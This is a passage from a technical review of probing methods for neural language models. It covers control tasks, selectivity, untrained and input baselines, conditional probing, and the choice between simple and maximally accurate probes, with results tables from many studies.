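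Pimentel and colleagues also question why researchers should penalise probes for memorising. Learning words is part of knowing a language, and it relies largely on memory. Choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising.

Whether memorised facts are of interest depends on where they are stored. A researcher would want to know if the language model has stored the fact that "dog" is a noun, but if only the probe has stored it, the fact came from the researcher's own labels. Control tasks measure how much the probe can memorise, because no model can have stored the random labels beforehand. Using selectivity to choose a probe still carries some risk, because a probe with little memory may miss facts that the model stored word by word, without a common pattern.

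Their third objection concerns Hewitt and Liang's examples of unselective probes going wrong, such as the probe that mistook proper nouns ending in -s for plurals. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this probe made fewer mistakes overall than the linear one, and that the example therefore supports using the most accurate probe. This fits their broader position that probing should estimate how much information a representation contains.

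Another problem with the subtraction is that the control score measures how much the probe could memorise, not how much it memorised while learning the real tags. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore doesn't mean that ELMo contributed 26 points of accuracy and the probe the other 71. The probe with a hidden layer may have read the tags from ELMo much as the linear probe did, and left most of its extra capacity unused. Barez and colleagues accordingly say that low selectivity leaves open where the accuracy came from.

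### The control score also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This seems to imply that the control score depends on the probe alone and should stay the same when the target model changes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*.

They compared a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers against their own method, which trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed in front of the sentence, so that the language model itself outputs the tag. They tested GPT-2 first with its trained weights and then with random ones. All figures are percentages.

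| Method | GPT-2 | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Probe with hidden layers | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Trained prefix | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Probe with hidden layers | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear probe | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

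On the trained model, the prefix has the lowest selectivity, so it looks like the method most prone to learning the task by itself. On the random model, it looks the least prone, because it scored 13.14 percent on the real tags, barely above the 12.58 percent that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Randomizing the weights also lowered the control scores for all three methods, so those scores depend on the target model as well as on the method.

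The finding refutes the claim that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It is less of a problem for selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang defined for a particular probe on a particular representation. Their comparison of ELMo's layers relies on control scores changing from one layer to the next. The trained prefix is also an unusual case because it works through all of GPT-2 and can use the model's ability to recognise and recall words, which makes it hard to separate the probe from the model.

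Random weights can make control labels harder or easier to learn. Replacing GPT-2's weights with random ones made the labels harder to learn, but the untrained contextualizer in Hewitt and Liang's experiment made them easier to learn than ELMo did, probably because it still received trained word embeddings. Wang and colleagues found that control scores in the Pythia models hardly changed between the first and last training steps. On many of their tasks, subtracting the control score therefore shifted the learning curve up or down without changing its shape.

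### Memorising and computing

A probe can also compute a property itself, without memorising anything. Suppose the activations contain two bits, and the researcher wants to know whether the model has computed their XOR. A probe with two ReLU units can compute it from the bits and will be right every time. The same probe is too small to memorise random labels for thousands of word types, so it will do poorly on the control task. Its selectivity will be high even though the probe, not the model, computed XOR. High selectivity is therefore evidence against the probe memorising labels, but not against it computing the property itself. For this reason, Barez and colleagues claim too much when they say high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

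Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this case in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs in Karel, an educational language for steering a robot around a grid. The robot can move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each program was preceded by five examples of a starting grid and the grid the program should produce, and the model learned to write programs that fit new examples. By the end of training, 92.4 percent of its programs were correct.

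The training text never showed the grid between two commands. Jin and Rinard tested whether the model nevertheless tracked the robot while writing a program. They trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle, and combined the three accuracies into one score. A linear probe scored 63.2, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3.

The model may track the robot's position, and the probe may read it off. Or the model may store only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe may have learned from its labels to carry out the commands. Random labels can't distinguish between these explanations because they would destroy the connection between the commands and the robot's position, so a probe that had learned to carry out the commands would also fail on them.

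Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the commands mean. In one version, they swapped "turn left" and "turn right". In the other, they gave all five commands new meanings so that, for example, "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left". They ran the same programs from the same starting grids under the new rules, recorded where the robot went, and trained new probes to predict this from the original activations. If the activations hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn to execute the list as well under the new rules as under the original ones.

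| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All the probes did worse with the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard conclude that the probe's own learning can't fully explain the original score. In five of the six comparisons in the table, the gap tended to widen as the model got better at writing correct programs. But scores with the new meanings remained high. The probe with two hidden layers scored 76.1 for rules the model had never encountered, so a capable probe can do much of this task without a model that tracks the robot.

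Swapping left and right could make the gap too small. The swap mostly produces a mirror image of the robot's path, so a probe could find the true path in the activations and reflect it. Changing all the commands could make the gap too large. Under the original rules, the two marker commands leave the robot where it is, but under the new ones all five commands move or turn it, so its path is harder to predict whatever the model represents. The prompt also includes the finished grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules only. This may give the original probes extra help.

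Jin and Rinard offer another sign that their control works. Early in training, the model wrote very repetitive programs, and the probes seemed to do well because they had so few cases to learn. Subtracting the score for swapped turns removed this apparent success. At one point, however, the model wrote only nine "pick up marker" commands, which mean the same thing with or without the swap, so the two scores could not differ.

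### Controls for prompts and reasoning steps

Recent work often probes whole prompts or reasoning steps, which have no word type to carry a label. Some papers keep the name "selectivity" but drop the rule that made memorising possible. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels on inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, gives each question in a test set one of four random answer letters. If the probe is tested on new questions, it cannot predict their letters, so its control accuracy will stay near 25 percent whatever its capacity, and selectivity will just be real-task accuracy minus chance.

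*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that no probe could learn. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, ten times. On parity, a task with two equally likely answers, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, while the real probes scored 99.97 percent or more. This makes luck an unlikely explanation but does not measure how much the probe could memorise.

The formula for selectivity varies too. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) shuffles the labels and divides the difference between real and control accuracy by the control accuracy. By that formula, the linear probe on ELMo would have a selectivity of 0.37 instead of 26.0 points.

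A better adaptation starts with the shortcut the probe could take. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They had each model work through a question step by step and saved its activations at every token. They then copied these activations, one token at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe had to predict this label from the activations alone. Its average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

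Earlier steps in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might use a shortcut: detect a step's position in the chain and predict the usual success rate for that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls against this.

The origin control gives all activations at the same position in the chain the same random label, as the word-type rule does with words. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions. The control probes averaged 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so they can read position to some extent. Selectivity was 0.221 and 0.197, respectively.

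The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the activations. A probe that relied only on position would do about as well on these labels as on the real ones. Control probes reached 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, leaving average selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though it was only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causes.

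Position therefore explains little of the probes' results. But the shuffling also mixes labels from different questions, and some questions may have many more recovering steps than others. A probe that could tell easy questions from hard ones would also outperform this control, even if it couldn't distinguish a useful step from a useless one within the same chain.

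## How well does the same probe do without the trained model?

Instead of changing the labels, as a control task does, researchers can keep the real labels and remove what the network learned. If the probe still scores nearly as well, the target model's training can't explain most of the probe's success. An untrained baseline fits the same probe to a copy of the target model with random weights. An input baseline predicts the same labels from the text or its word embeddings, without the model's later layers.

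### An untrained network that tags words

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, studied which kinds of training teach a network the most about grammar. They trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks used in ELMo, on news text. Each learned to predict words, translate English into German, predict the next sentence, or reproduce its input (an autoencoder). For comparison, they also tested an untrained LSTM with random word embeddings and weights.

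Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank or supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. Zhang and Bowman also scored a lookup rule that gives each word its most frequent label in the training data. They repeated the experiment with 10 percent and 1 percent of the probe's training sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the fourth column is for the untrained LSTM's first layer.

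| Label | Probe's training data | Lookup rule | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10 percent | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1 percent | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10 percent | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1 percent | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained LSTM scored only 3.2 points below the best trained one on parts of speech. Its improvement over the lookup rule, which ignores context, was more than half as large as the trained network's. When the probe was trained on 1 percent of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the gap grew to 20.3 points and the untrained network did worse than the lookup rule.

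The number of labels used to train the probe even changed which network looked better. With all the labels, the untrained LSTM beat every autoencoder at tagging parts of speech, so learning to reproduce text seemed to have destroyed information about grammar. With 1 percent of the labels, every autoencoder's first layer beat the untrained one. The gap between a trained and an untrained network therefore depends partly on the number of labels, and testing only one training size can be misleading. Measures of description length, explained in a later section, include this dependence in the score.

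The untrained LSTM also helps explain differences between layers. Its first layer scored 93.8 percent on parts of speech and its second 90.3. Researchers had found the same order in trained translation models. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the order comes from the architecture, since it appears without any training. The order in trained models therefore may not mean that training put grammar in the lower layer.

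### Why random weights preserve the input

Random weights rarely destroy information. If a random matrix has at least as many outputs as inputs, it almost certainly maps different inputs to different outputs. A simple recurrent network shows how the context gets in. At each word it computes

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

where x_t is the embedding of the current word, h_{t−1} is the activation vector from the previous word, and W and U are weight matrices. For small inputs, tanh(z) is close to z, so

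h_t ≈ W x_t + U W x_{t−1} + U² W x_{t−2} + …

Each word enters the sum through a matrix that depends on how far back the word is. "Dog" therefore adds one vector to the sum when it is the current word and a different one when it is the previous word, and a probe can learn to recognise both. An LSTM adds gates that strengthen or weaken these terms, but it mixes words in much the same way.

Zhang and Bowman checked this by training probes to name a neighbouring word from the activations at one position, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. The probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones. So with enough labels, a probe on an untrained network can learn that "love" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "to".

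Such a probe needs many examples because random embeddings make "the" no more similar to "a" than to "to". Training gives similar activations to words that behave alike, so what the probe learns about one word carries over to others like it. Zhang and Bowman's results for the embeddings alone fit this explanation. With all the labels, random embeddings scored 90.2 percent on parts of speech, and the best of the trained embeddings scored 90.6. With 1 percent of the labels, the scores were 79.5 and 89.7.

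Probes tagged words more accurately on the trained LSTMs than on the untrained ones, even though the trained LSTMs' activations revealed less about the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks had learned real syntactic features and that the probes did more than memorise combinations of words.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubted that experiments of this kind can show so much. They found that a small probe could identify the next word up to 62.3 percent of the time from BERT's activations, but only about 12 percent or less from BERT's input embeddings. They proposed that researchers first rule out the "context-only hypothesis" that the probe uses only the identities of nearby words.

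They think the untrained baseline doesn't rule this out. A probe that can't identify the exact neighbouring word may still recover a similar one, which is often just as useful for tagging. A trained network could therefore beat an untrained one by compressing the context better, without representing grammar. This objection is weaker for parts of speech than for dependency trees. A part of speech is largely a class of words that behave alike, so a network that groups words this way has learned much of what the label means.

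### Different ways to randomise

"Untrained" can mean several things. Zhang and Bowman randomised all the model's weights, so their comparison measures the effect of all the training. Hewitt and Liang's untrained contextualizer kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so their comparison measures only what the later layers learned. Sam Marks shuffled the weights within each matrix of LLaMA-2-13B, which keeps their values but scrambles their order. Researchers have since run similar comparisons on sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers.

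The untrained baseline also depends on the architecture. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy on the Penn Treebank tags. Their reported figures imply that a probe with one hidden layer scored about 97 percent on BERT and 83 percent on the random copy. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM scored much higher than the random copy, at 93.8 percent. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Ray Choudhury and Kalra used BERT's last layer and trained their probes differently. But a random recurrent network gives the nearest words the most weight, which suits tagging, while random attention doesn't favour nearby words. An untrained baseline may therefore be low just because the architecture does little that is useful before training.

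Ray Choudhury and Kalra were mainly interested in the test data. In edge probing, a popular set of tests at the time, a probe labels a word or phrase, or a pair of them, from the activations alone. They found that a rule that recalls exact repetitions from the training data could solve 97 percent of the part-of-speech items from the Penn Treebank. On the remaining 3 percent, BERT scored 84.3 percent and the random copy 48.8 percent. On the items the rule could not solve in a second corpus, a linear probe scored 79.7 percent with BERT and 25.9 percent with the random copy.

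They concluded that biased test data largely explains why random networks had scored so well. But the filter exaggerates the difference between trained and random networks, because it keeps only the items on which memorising fails, so any method that relies on memory must do badly. Even after filtering, the gap was sometimes small. When the task was to decide whether two words in the Penn Treebank had a direct grammatical link, linear probes scored 64.5 percent on BERT and 63.1 percent on its random copy. With a hidden layer in the probe, the scores were 86.7 and 80.1 percent.

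Kunz and Kuhlmann raise the more basic problem that an untrained network differs from the trained one in many properties, not just one. Training may make activations larger, sparser or more concentrated in a few directions, and any of these changes can help or hinder a probe.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate such changes in 13 trained image networks. They fitted a decoder that used a layer's output to reconstruct the patch of input the layer had received, and measured R², the share of variance the decoder reproduced. They randomised one layer at a time and gave it the same patches as the trained version, so the rest of the network could not affect the comparison.

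In 10 of the 13 networks, the random layers preserved more of their input on average than the trained ones, much as the untrained LSTMs preserved more information about neighbouring words. The average difference ranged from 0.103 in favour of random layers to 0.039 in favour of trained ones.

Spiridonov and colleagues then copied one property at a time from the trained layer to the random one. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where V contains directions in the input, U contains directions in the output, and Σ holds the strength of the connection between each pair. Copying the trained directions improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 networks. Copying the trained strengths made it worse in all 13, as did matching how often each channel was active. Copying the trained scale and shift from batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, made reconstruction worse in 9 of the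 10 networks that use it.

These effects can cancel out. In ResNet50, trained and random layers differed by only 0.003 on average, yet copying the directions raised R² by 0.035, while copying the strengths and matching the activity lowered it by 0.021 and 0.022, respectively. A small gap between a trained and an untrained network therefore doesn't show that training changed little. Spiridonov and colleagues add that their controls show associations, not causes, and no single property explained the gap in every network.

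They also tested whether the decoder's own capacity affected the results, using a ladder of decoders on 20 layers from five networks. The simplest was linear, and the others added a hidden layer with 1, 4 or 16 times as many units as the layer had output channels. They set two standards in advance, and the decoders failed both:

- R² should change by less than 0.01 between the two largest decoders in at least 80 percent of cases. It did so in 63 percent.
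- Decoders fitted to shuffled patches should score below 0.1 in at least 90 percent of cases. They did so in 58 percent.

The absolute scores therefore depend on the decoder. The difference between trained and random layers was more stable, and kept the same sign from the simplest decoder to the largest in 18 of 20 layers. It typically changed by about 0.01, so Spiridonov and colleagues don't interpret effects smaller than that. In three of the ten networks where random layers did better, the difference is below this limit.

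### Conditional probing

An input baseline avoids having to choose how to randomise a network. The usual method is to fit one probe to the activations and another to the word embeddings, then subtract the second score from the first. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) showed that this subtraction can be misleading when the activations and embeddings contain different information.

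Suppose half of the words in a text are nouns and half are verbs, and 90 percent have their usual tag. The word embedding B encodes the usual tag as +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. The representation R is 0 when the usual tag is right. When it is wrong, R is +2 if the word is really a noun and −2 if it is really a verb. A probe on B alone is right 90 percent of the time. A probe on R alone gets the 10 percent of exceptions right and guesses correctly on half of the rest, for a total of 55 percent. A linear probe on both is always right, because B + R is positive for every noun and negative for every verb. Yet subtracting B's accuracy from R's gives −35 points, which wrongly suggests that the representation adds nothing useful.

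Conditional probing measures that contribution. It fits one probe to the baseline joined to the representation, and another to the baseline joined to a string of zeros:

conditional score = PERF([B; R]) − PERF([B; 0])

In the example, this is 100 − 90 = 10 points. The zeros only fill the space where the representation would be, so PERF([B; 0]) should equal PERF(B). The conditional score therefore exceeds the ordinary subtraction by PERF([B; R]) − PERF(R), which is what the probe gains when the embedding is added to the representation. Ordinary subtraction lowers a layer's score for losing information that the embedding had, while conditional probing does not.

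Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes. They measured usable information, the number of bits about a label that a probe of a given type can extract. The table shows how many bits each layer adds beyond the embeddings.

| Property | First layer, subtraction | Second layer, subtraction | First layer, conditional | Second layer, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
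| Part of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Selectivity did not show whether ELMo's first layer leads on parts of speech only because it gives easier access to the words. On the 17 tags, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 when the probe also has the embeddings, so access to the words accounts for about half of the lead.

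In RoBERTa, ordinary subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that mainly the information already in the embeddings fades, while the information missing from them lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same pattern.

Conditional probing doesn't remove the capacity confound. It compares a probe given the word embedding and the representation with a baseline given the embedding and zeros. Weights on the zeros have no effect, so the first probe has more useful inputs. An untrained network would also get a positive conditional score on parts of speech, because its activations contain information about neighbouring words that the embedding lacks. Replacing the zeros with activations from an untrained copy of the network would give a stricter test of what training added.

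### Surface cues in requests for tools

Recent studies of large language models usually compare probes with classifiers that work directly on the text. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model represents what a request will require before it starts to answer. They labeled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. These three yes-or-no labels make eight combinations, so guessing would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time.

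They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using activations at the last token of the prompt, and trained three text classifiers on the same requests. The bag-of-words classifier uses single words and pairs of words, the n-gram classifier adds short strings of characters, and the third uses E5, a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. The test sets were 920 new requests and 220 requests with misleading wording. One of the misleading requests mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request itself contains the answer. The table gives the percentage of requests with all three labels correct.

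| Method | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| N-grams | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |

Text classifiers can thus reach most of the 94.0 percent from the words alone, and the probes lead the best one by only 8.0 points. On the misleading requests, all the methods got worse, but the probes' lead grew to 21.8 points, so they used something that these text classifiers missed. Surface cues still affected the probes considerably, since their accuracy fell by 33.6 points.

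The probes were most accurate on misleading requests about changes in the world, at 97.3 percent, compared with 72.7 percent on outside information and 67.1 percent on processing. The rule for labelling changes in the world depends on the literal verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user plans to book one. A probe may therefore need little more than verb recognition to do well on this label.

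The study's title refers to a second comparison, between the probes and Llama's written answers. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four examples and asked it to classify the requests in words, it got all three labels right only 68.0 percent of the time. They describe the information as present in the activations but not reliably expressed. However, the bag-of-words classifier, which has no access to Llama, also beat Llama's answers, by 15 points. Both the classifier and the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while Llama had only four, so much of the gap may come from the extra labels. Choo and colleagues note that probing and prompting have different kinds of access to the model.

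In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read five factors that affect how people assign blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. In all five models, these probes beat probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed near chance. Only the probes for the three largest models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, also beat a classifier based on the words of the story across most layers. Comparing only with the shuffled-label probes would have overstated the evidence for the two smaller models.

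Yu and colleagues also fitted probes to 64 random combinations of the activations, and their original probes generally did better. This comparison tests whether a few random combinations are enough for the task. It doesn't show how well a probe would do without the trained model, because the combinations still come from that model's activations.

### When the label and the dataset are the same

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that language models represent different kinds of reasoning separately. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 problems each in deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some evidence). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy.

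However, each kind of problem came from a different benchmark. The deductive problems had a passage and four possible answers, the inductive ones were science questions with four answers, and the abductive ones had only two answers. A probe could therefore tell the three kinds apart by identifying the benchmark, without detecting anything about reasoning. A rule that used only the number of answers could get two thirds of the problems right, by labelling every abductive problem correctly and guessing between the other two kinds. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3 percent for their version of this rule. When they left out the abductive problems, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of answers wasn't its only cue.

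To control for format, they used regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of answers and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained scored about 33.5 percent, close to the 33.3 percent expected by chance. They concluded that format explained the whole separation.

The drop to chance is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark and the label are the same variable. Regressing on the benchmark removes each group's average activation, which leaves all three groups with practically the same average. A linear probe of this kind relies on differences between those averages, so without them the best fit sets all its weights to zero and the probe can only guess. The score would have fallen to chance even if the model had represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly.

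Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real signal, and suggest controlling only for the number of answers and the length of the response. Their experiment still shows that the original 100 percent was not evidence of separate kinds of reasoning, because the design can't distinguish the kind of reasoning from the benchmark. No statistical correction can fix that afterwards, but writing problems of every kind in the same format would avoid it. Choo and colleagues did something similar in half of their training data, where each scenario appears in eight versions, one for each combination of labels.

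### How strong should an input baseline be?

If the text classifier used as a baseline is too weak to pick up a cue that the probe can use, the researcher may credit the model with knowledge that was already in the wording. A baseline with unlimited capacity would be no better, because no probe on the activations could beat it, by the data processing inequality. Beating a text classifier therefore shows only that the information is easier for the probe to extract from the activations than for that classifier to extract from the text.

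Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, built a deliberately strong baseline for studying contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes items from the benchmark meant to test it. A contamination probe is meant to separate items the model may have seen from items it hasn't. The baseline has the same task but uses averaged token embeddings, short strings of characters, simple counts such as length and punctuation, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text.

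On WikiMIA, a common test set for this purpose, the control reached an accuracy of 0.86. The items that models may have seen are older than the others, so their topics and vocabulary differ, and a probe that separates them may be detecting the date. Braun's procedure therefore withholds a verdict on WikiMIA. When Braun compared training and validation text from the Pile, a large public collection, the control scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about chance.

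Subtracting the control's accuracy from the probe's can be as misleading when the control has too much capacity as when it has too little. Braun generated artificial activations with no trace of memorisation and counted how often the method falsely detected contamination. It did so 3 percent of the time with 96 control features, 53 percent with 400 and 99 percent with 1,200. As the number of features grew, the control had more weights to estimate from the same number of examples, and its accuracy on held-out items fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

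Braun's solution is to compare layers with each other. If the weights w_l given to the layers sum to zero, the control's accuracy c drops out:

Σ w_l (a_l − c) = Σ w_l a_l

where a_l is the probe's accuracy at layer l. This removes the dependence on the size of the control, but it requires an estimate of how accuracy would vary across layers without any contamination. Braun obtained one by dividing the uncontaminated items into two groups that differed in surface features, and training probes to separate them.

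That estimate was noisy. Braun tested a model whose developers had deliberately added benchmark items to its training data, either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests seemed to detect the items, with a p-value of 0.0075, but that test used items added 7 times, and items added 50 times should leave a stronger trace. When Braun accounted for the noise in the estimate, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and none of the four tests supported a finding of contamination.

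## Should a probe be as simple as possible or as accurate as possible?

Some researchers prefer simple probes, usually linear ones, because these can do little of the task by themselves. Others prefer the most accurate probe they can train, because a weaker one misses information that the activations contain. The better choice depends on whether researchers want to study how a network arranges information, which suits a simple probe, or measure how much information is there, which suits an accurate one.

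### The case for simple probes

A model's own later layers also read its activations. In a transformer, each later layer begins by multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights, and the last step, which scores every possible next token, is only such a multiplication, apart from some rescaling. So a later layer can use a single row of weights to pick up a property that a linear probe can read, but if reading the property takes a hidden layer, the later layer may have to do similar computation before it can use the property.

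Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that a feature the model reads through a linear map must lie in the same subspace of the activations in every context. The theorem adds little to its premise, since it covers only features that a linear map can read. In a more informative experiment, they trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with one that had a hidden layer. The model got about 95 percent of the validation problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent. The linear probe succeeded in exactly the runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as transformers with linear outputs tend to do. This suggests that models make information linearly readable at least partly because their own components read it through linear maps.

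The other argument for simple probes is their low capacity. Belinkov quotes an early warning that a complex probe may pick out features that the network doesn't use. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks trained on the structures of molecules and materials, gives an example. It uses linear regression to remove chemical composition from the activations, then probes what is left for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe had an R² of about −0.003, as expected if nothing remained. Gradient-boosted trees, a much more flexible method, had an R² of 0.68 to 0.95.

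The regression had removed only the linear part of this information, and the trees recovered it from the nonlinear traces that remained. The linear probe could therefore no longer find the composition, but its score would be misleading as evidence that the composition was gone.

Linear readability also doesn't show that the model uses a property. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access.

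### The case for the most accurate probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should estimate mutual information. Let T be a word's part-of-speech tag and R its representation. The uncertainty about the tag, before anyone looks at the representation, is the entropy

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of tag t. H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known, and mutual information is the difference:

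I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that requires the true probability p(t | r) of each tag given each representation. A probe supplies its own estimate, q(t | r). Its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) for the correct tags, so it is high when the probe gives correct tags low probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

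H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that result from using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, so H_q(T | R) is at least as large as H(T | R), and therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits, and their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The representations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would give a lower bound of 3.01 bits, which is also correct but further from the true value. The best probe for this purpose is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex it is. As with accuracy, the cross-entropy must be measured on new text.

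Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because, if the goal is to measure information, a probe that has learned the task well measures it better.

### What a perfect probe would measure

The same paper also shows how little mutual information reveals about a model. Suppose that BERT never produces the same embedding for two different sentences or positions. In principle, one could then recover the sentence S from its embeddings. Each step of processing can only lose information, so

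I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them must be equal. BERT's embeddings contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that embeddings are unique because two vectors of real numbers are so unlikely to be identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design of GPT-2 and most current language models. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations at the last token is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights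 that give the two prompts different activations, and showed that gradient descent does not move the weights into the zero set. The proof doesn't cover models with deliberately rounded weights, but billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same activations.

They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations at all positions. It tries vocabulary items at the first position until the activations match, then does the same at each later position.

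The proof covers both trained and randomly initialised models. Every layer of a trained transformer and of its untrained copy therefore contains the same information about any property of the prompt, if all positions are included. A perfect probe would give the same result on every layer of both models. It would measure how well a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about language and not about the model.

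Models differ in how hard the information is to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this distinction for GPT-2, whose activations determine the input text even though computing the text from them efficiently is difficult. Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the strongest probe, but they likewise concluded that researchers should work on defining ease of extraction, which such a probe doesn't measure.

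### Control functions and gain

To put their estimates in context, Pimentel and colleagues used a control function c, which transforms the representation and discards some of its information. Theirs identifies the word from its BERT embedding and replaces the embedding with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the influence of context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

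With perfect probes, this would measure how much the rest of the sentence reveals about the tag beyond what the word itself reveals. Pimentel and colleagues replaced each H with the cross-entropy of a probe. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. Their main control used fastText vectors, which are word embeddings trained separately for each language.

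They ran tests in eleven languages on parts of speech and on dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and its parent, such as subject or object. The values in the table are in bits. The middle columns give the uncertainty about the part of speech that remains with each kind of embedding. Some gains differ slightly from the difference between these columns because of rounding.

| Language | BERT | fastText | Gain, parts of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
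|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
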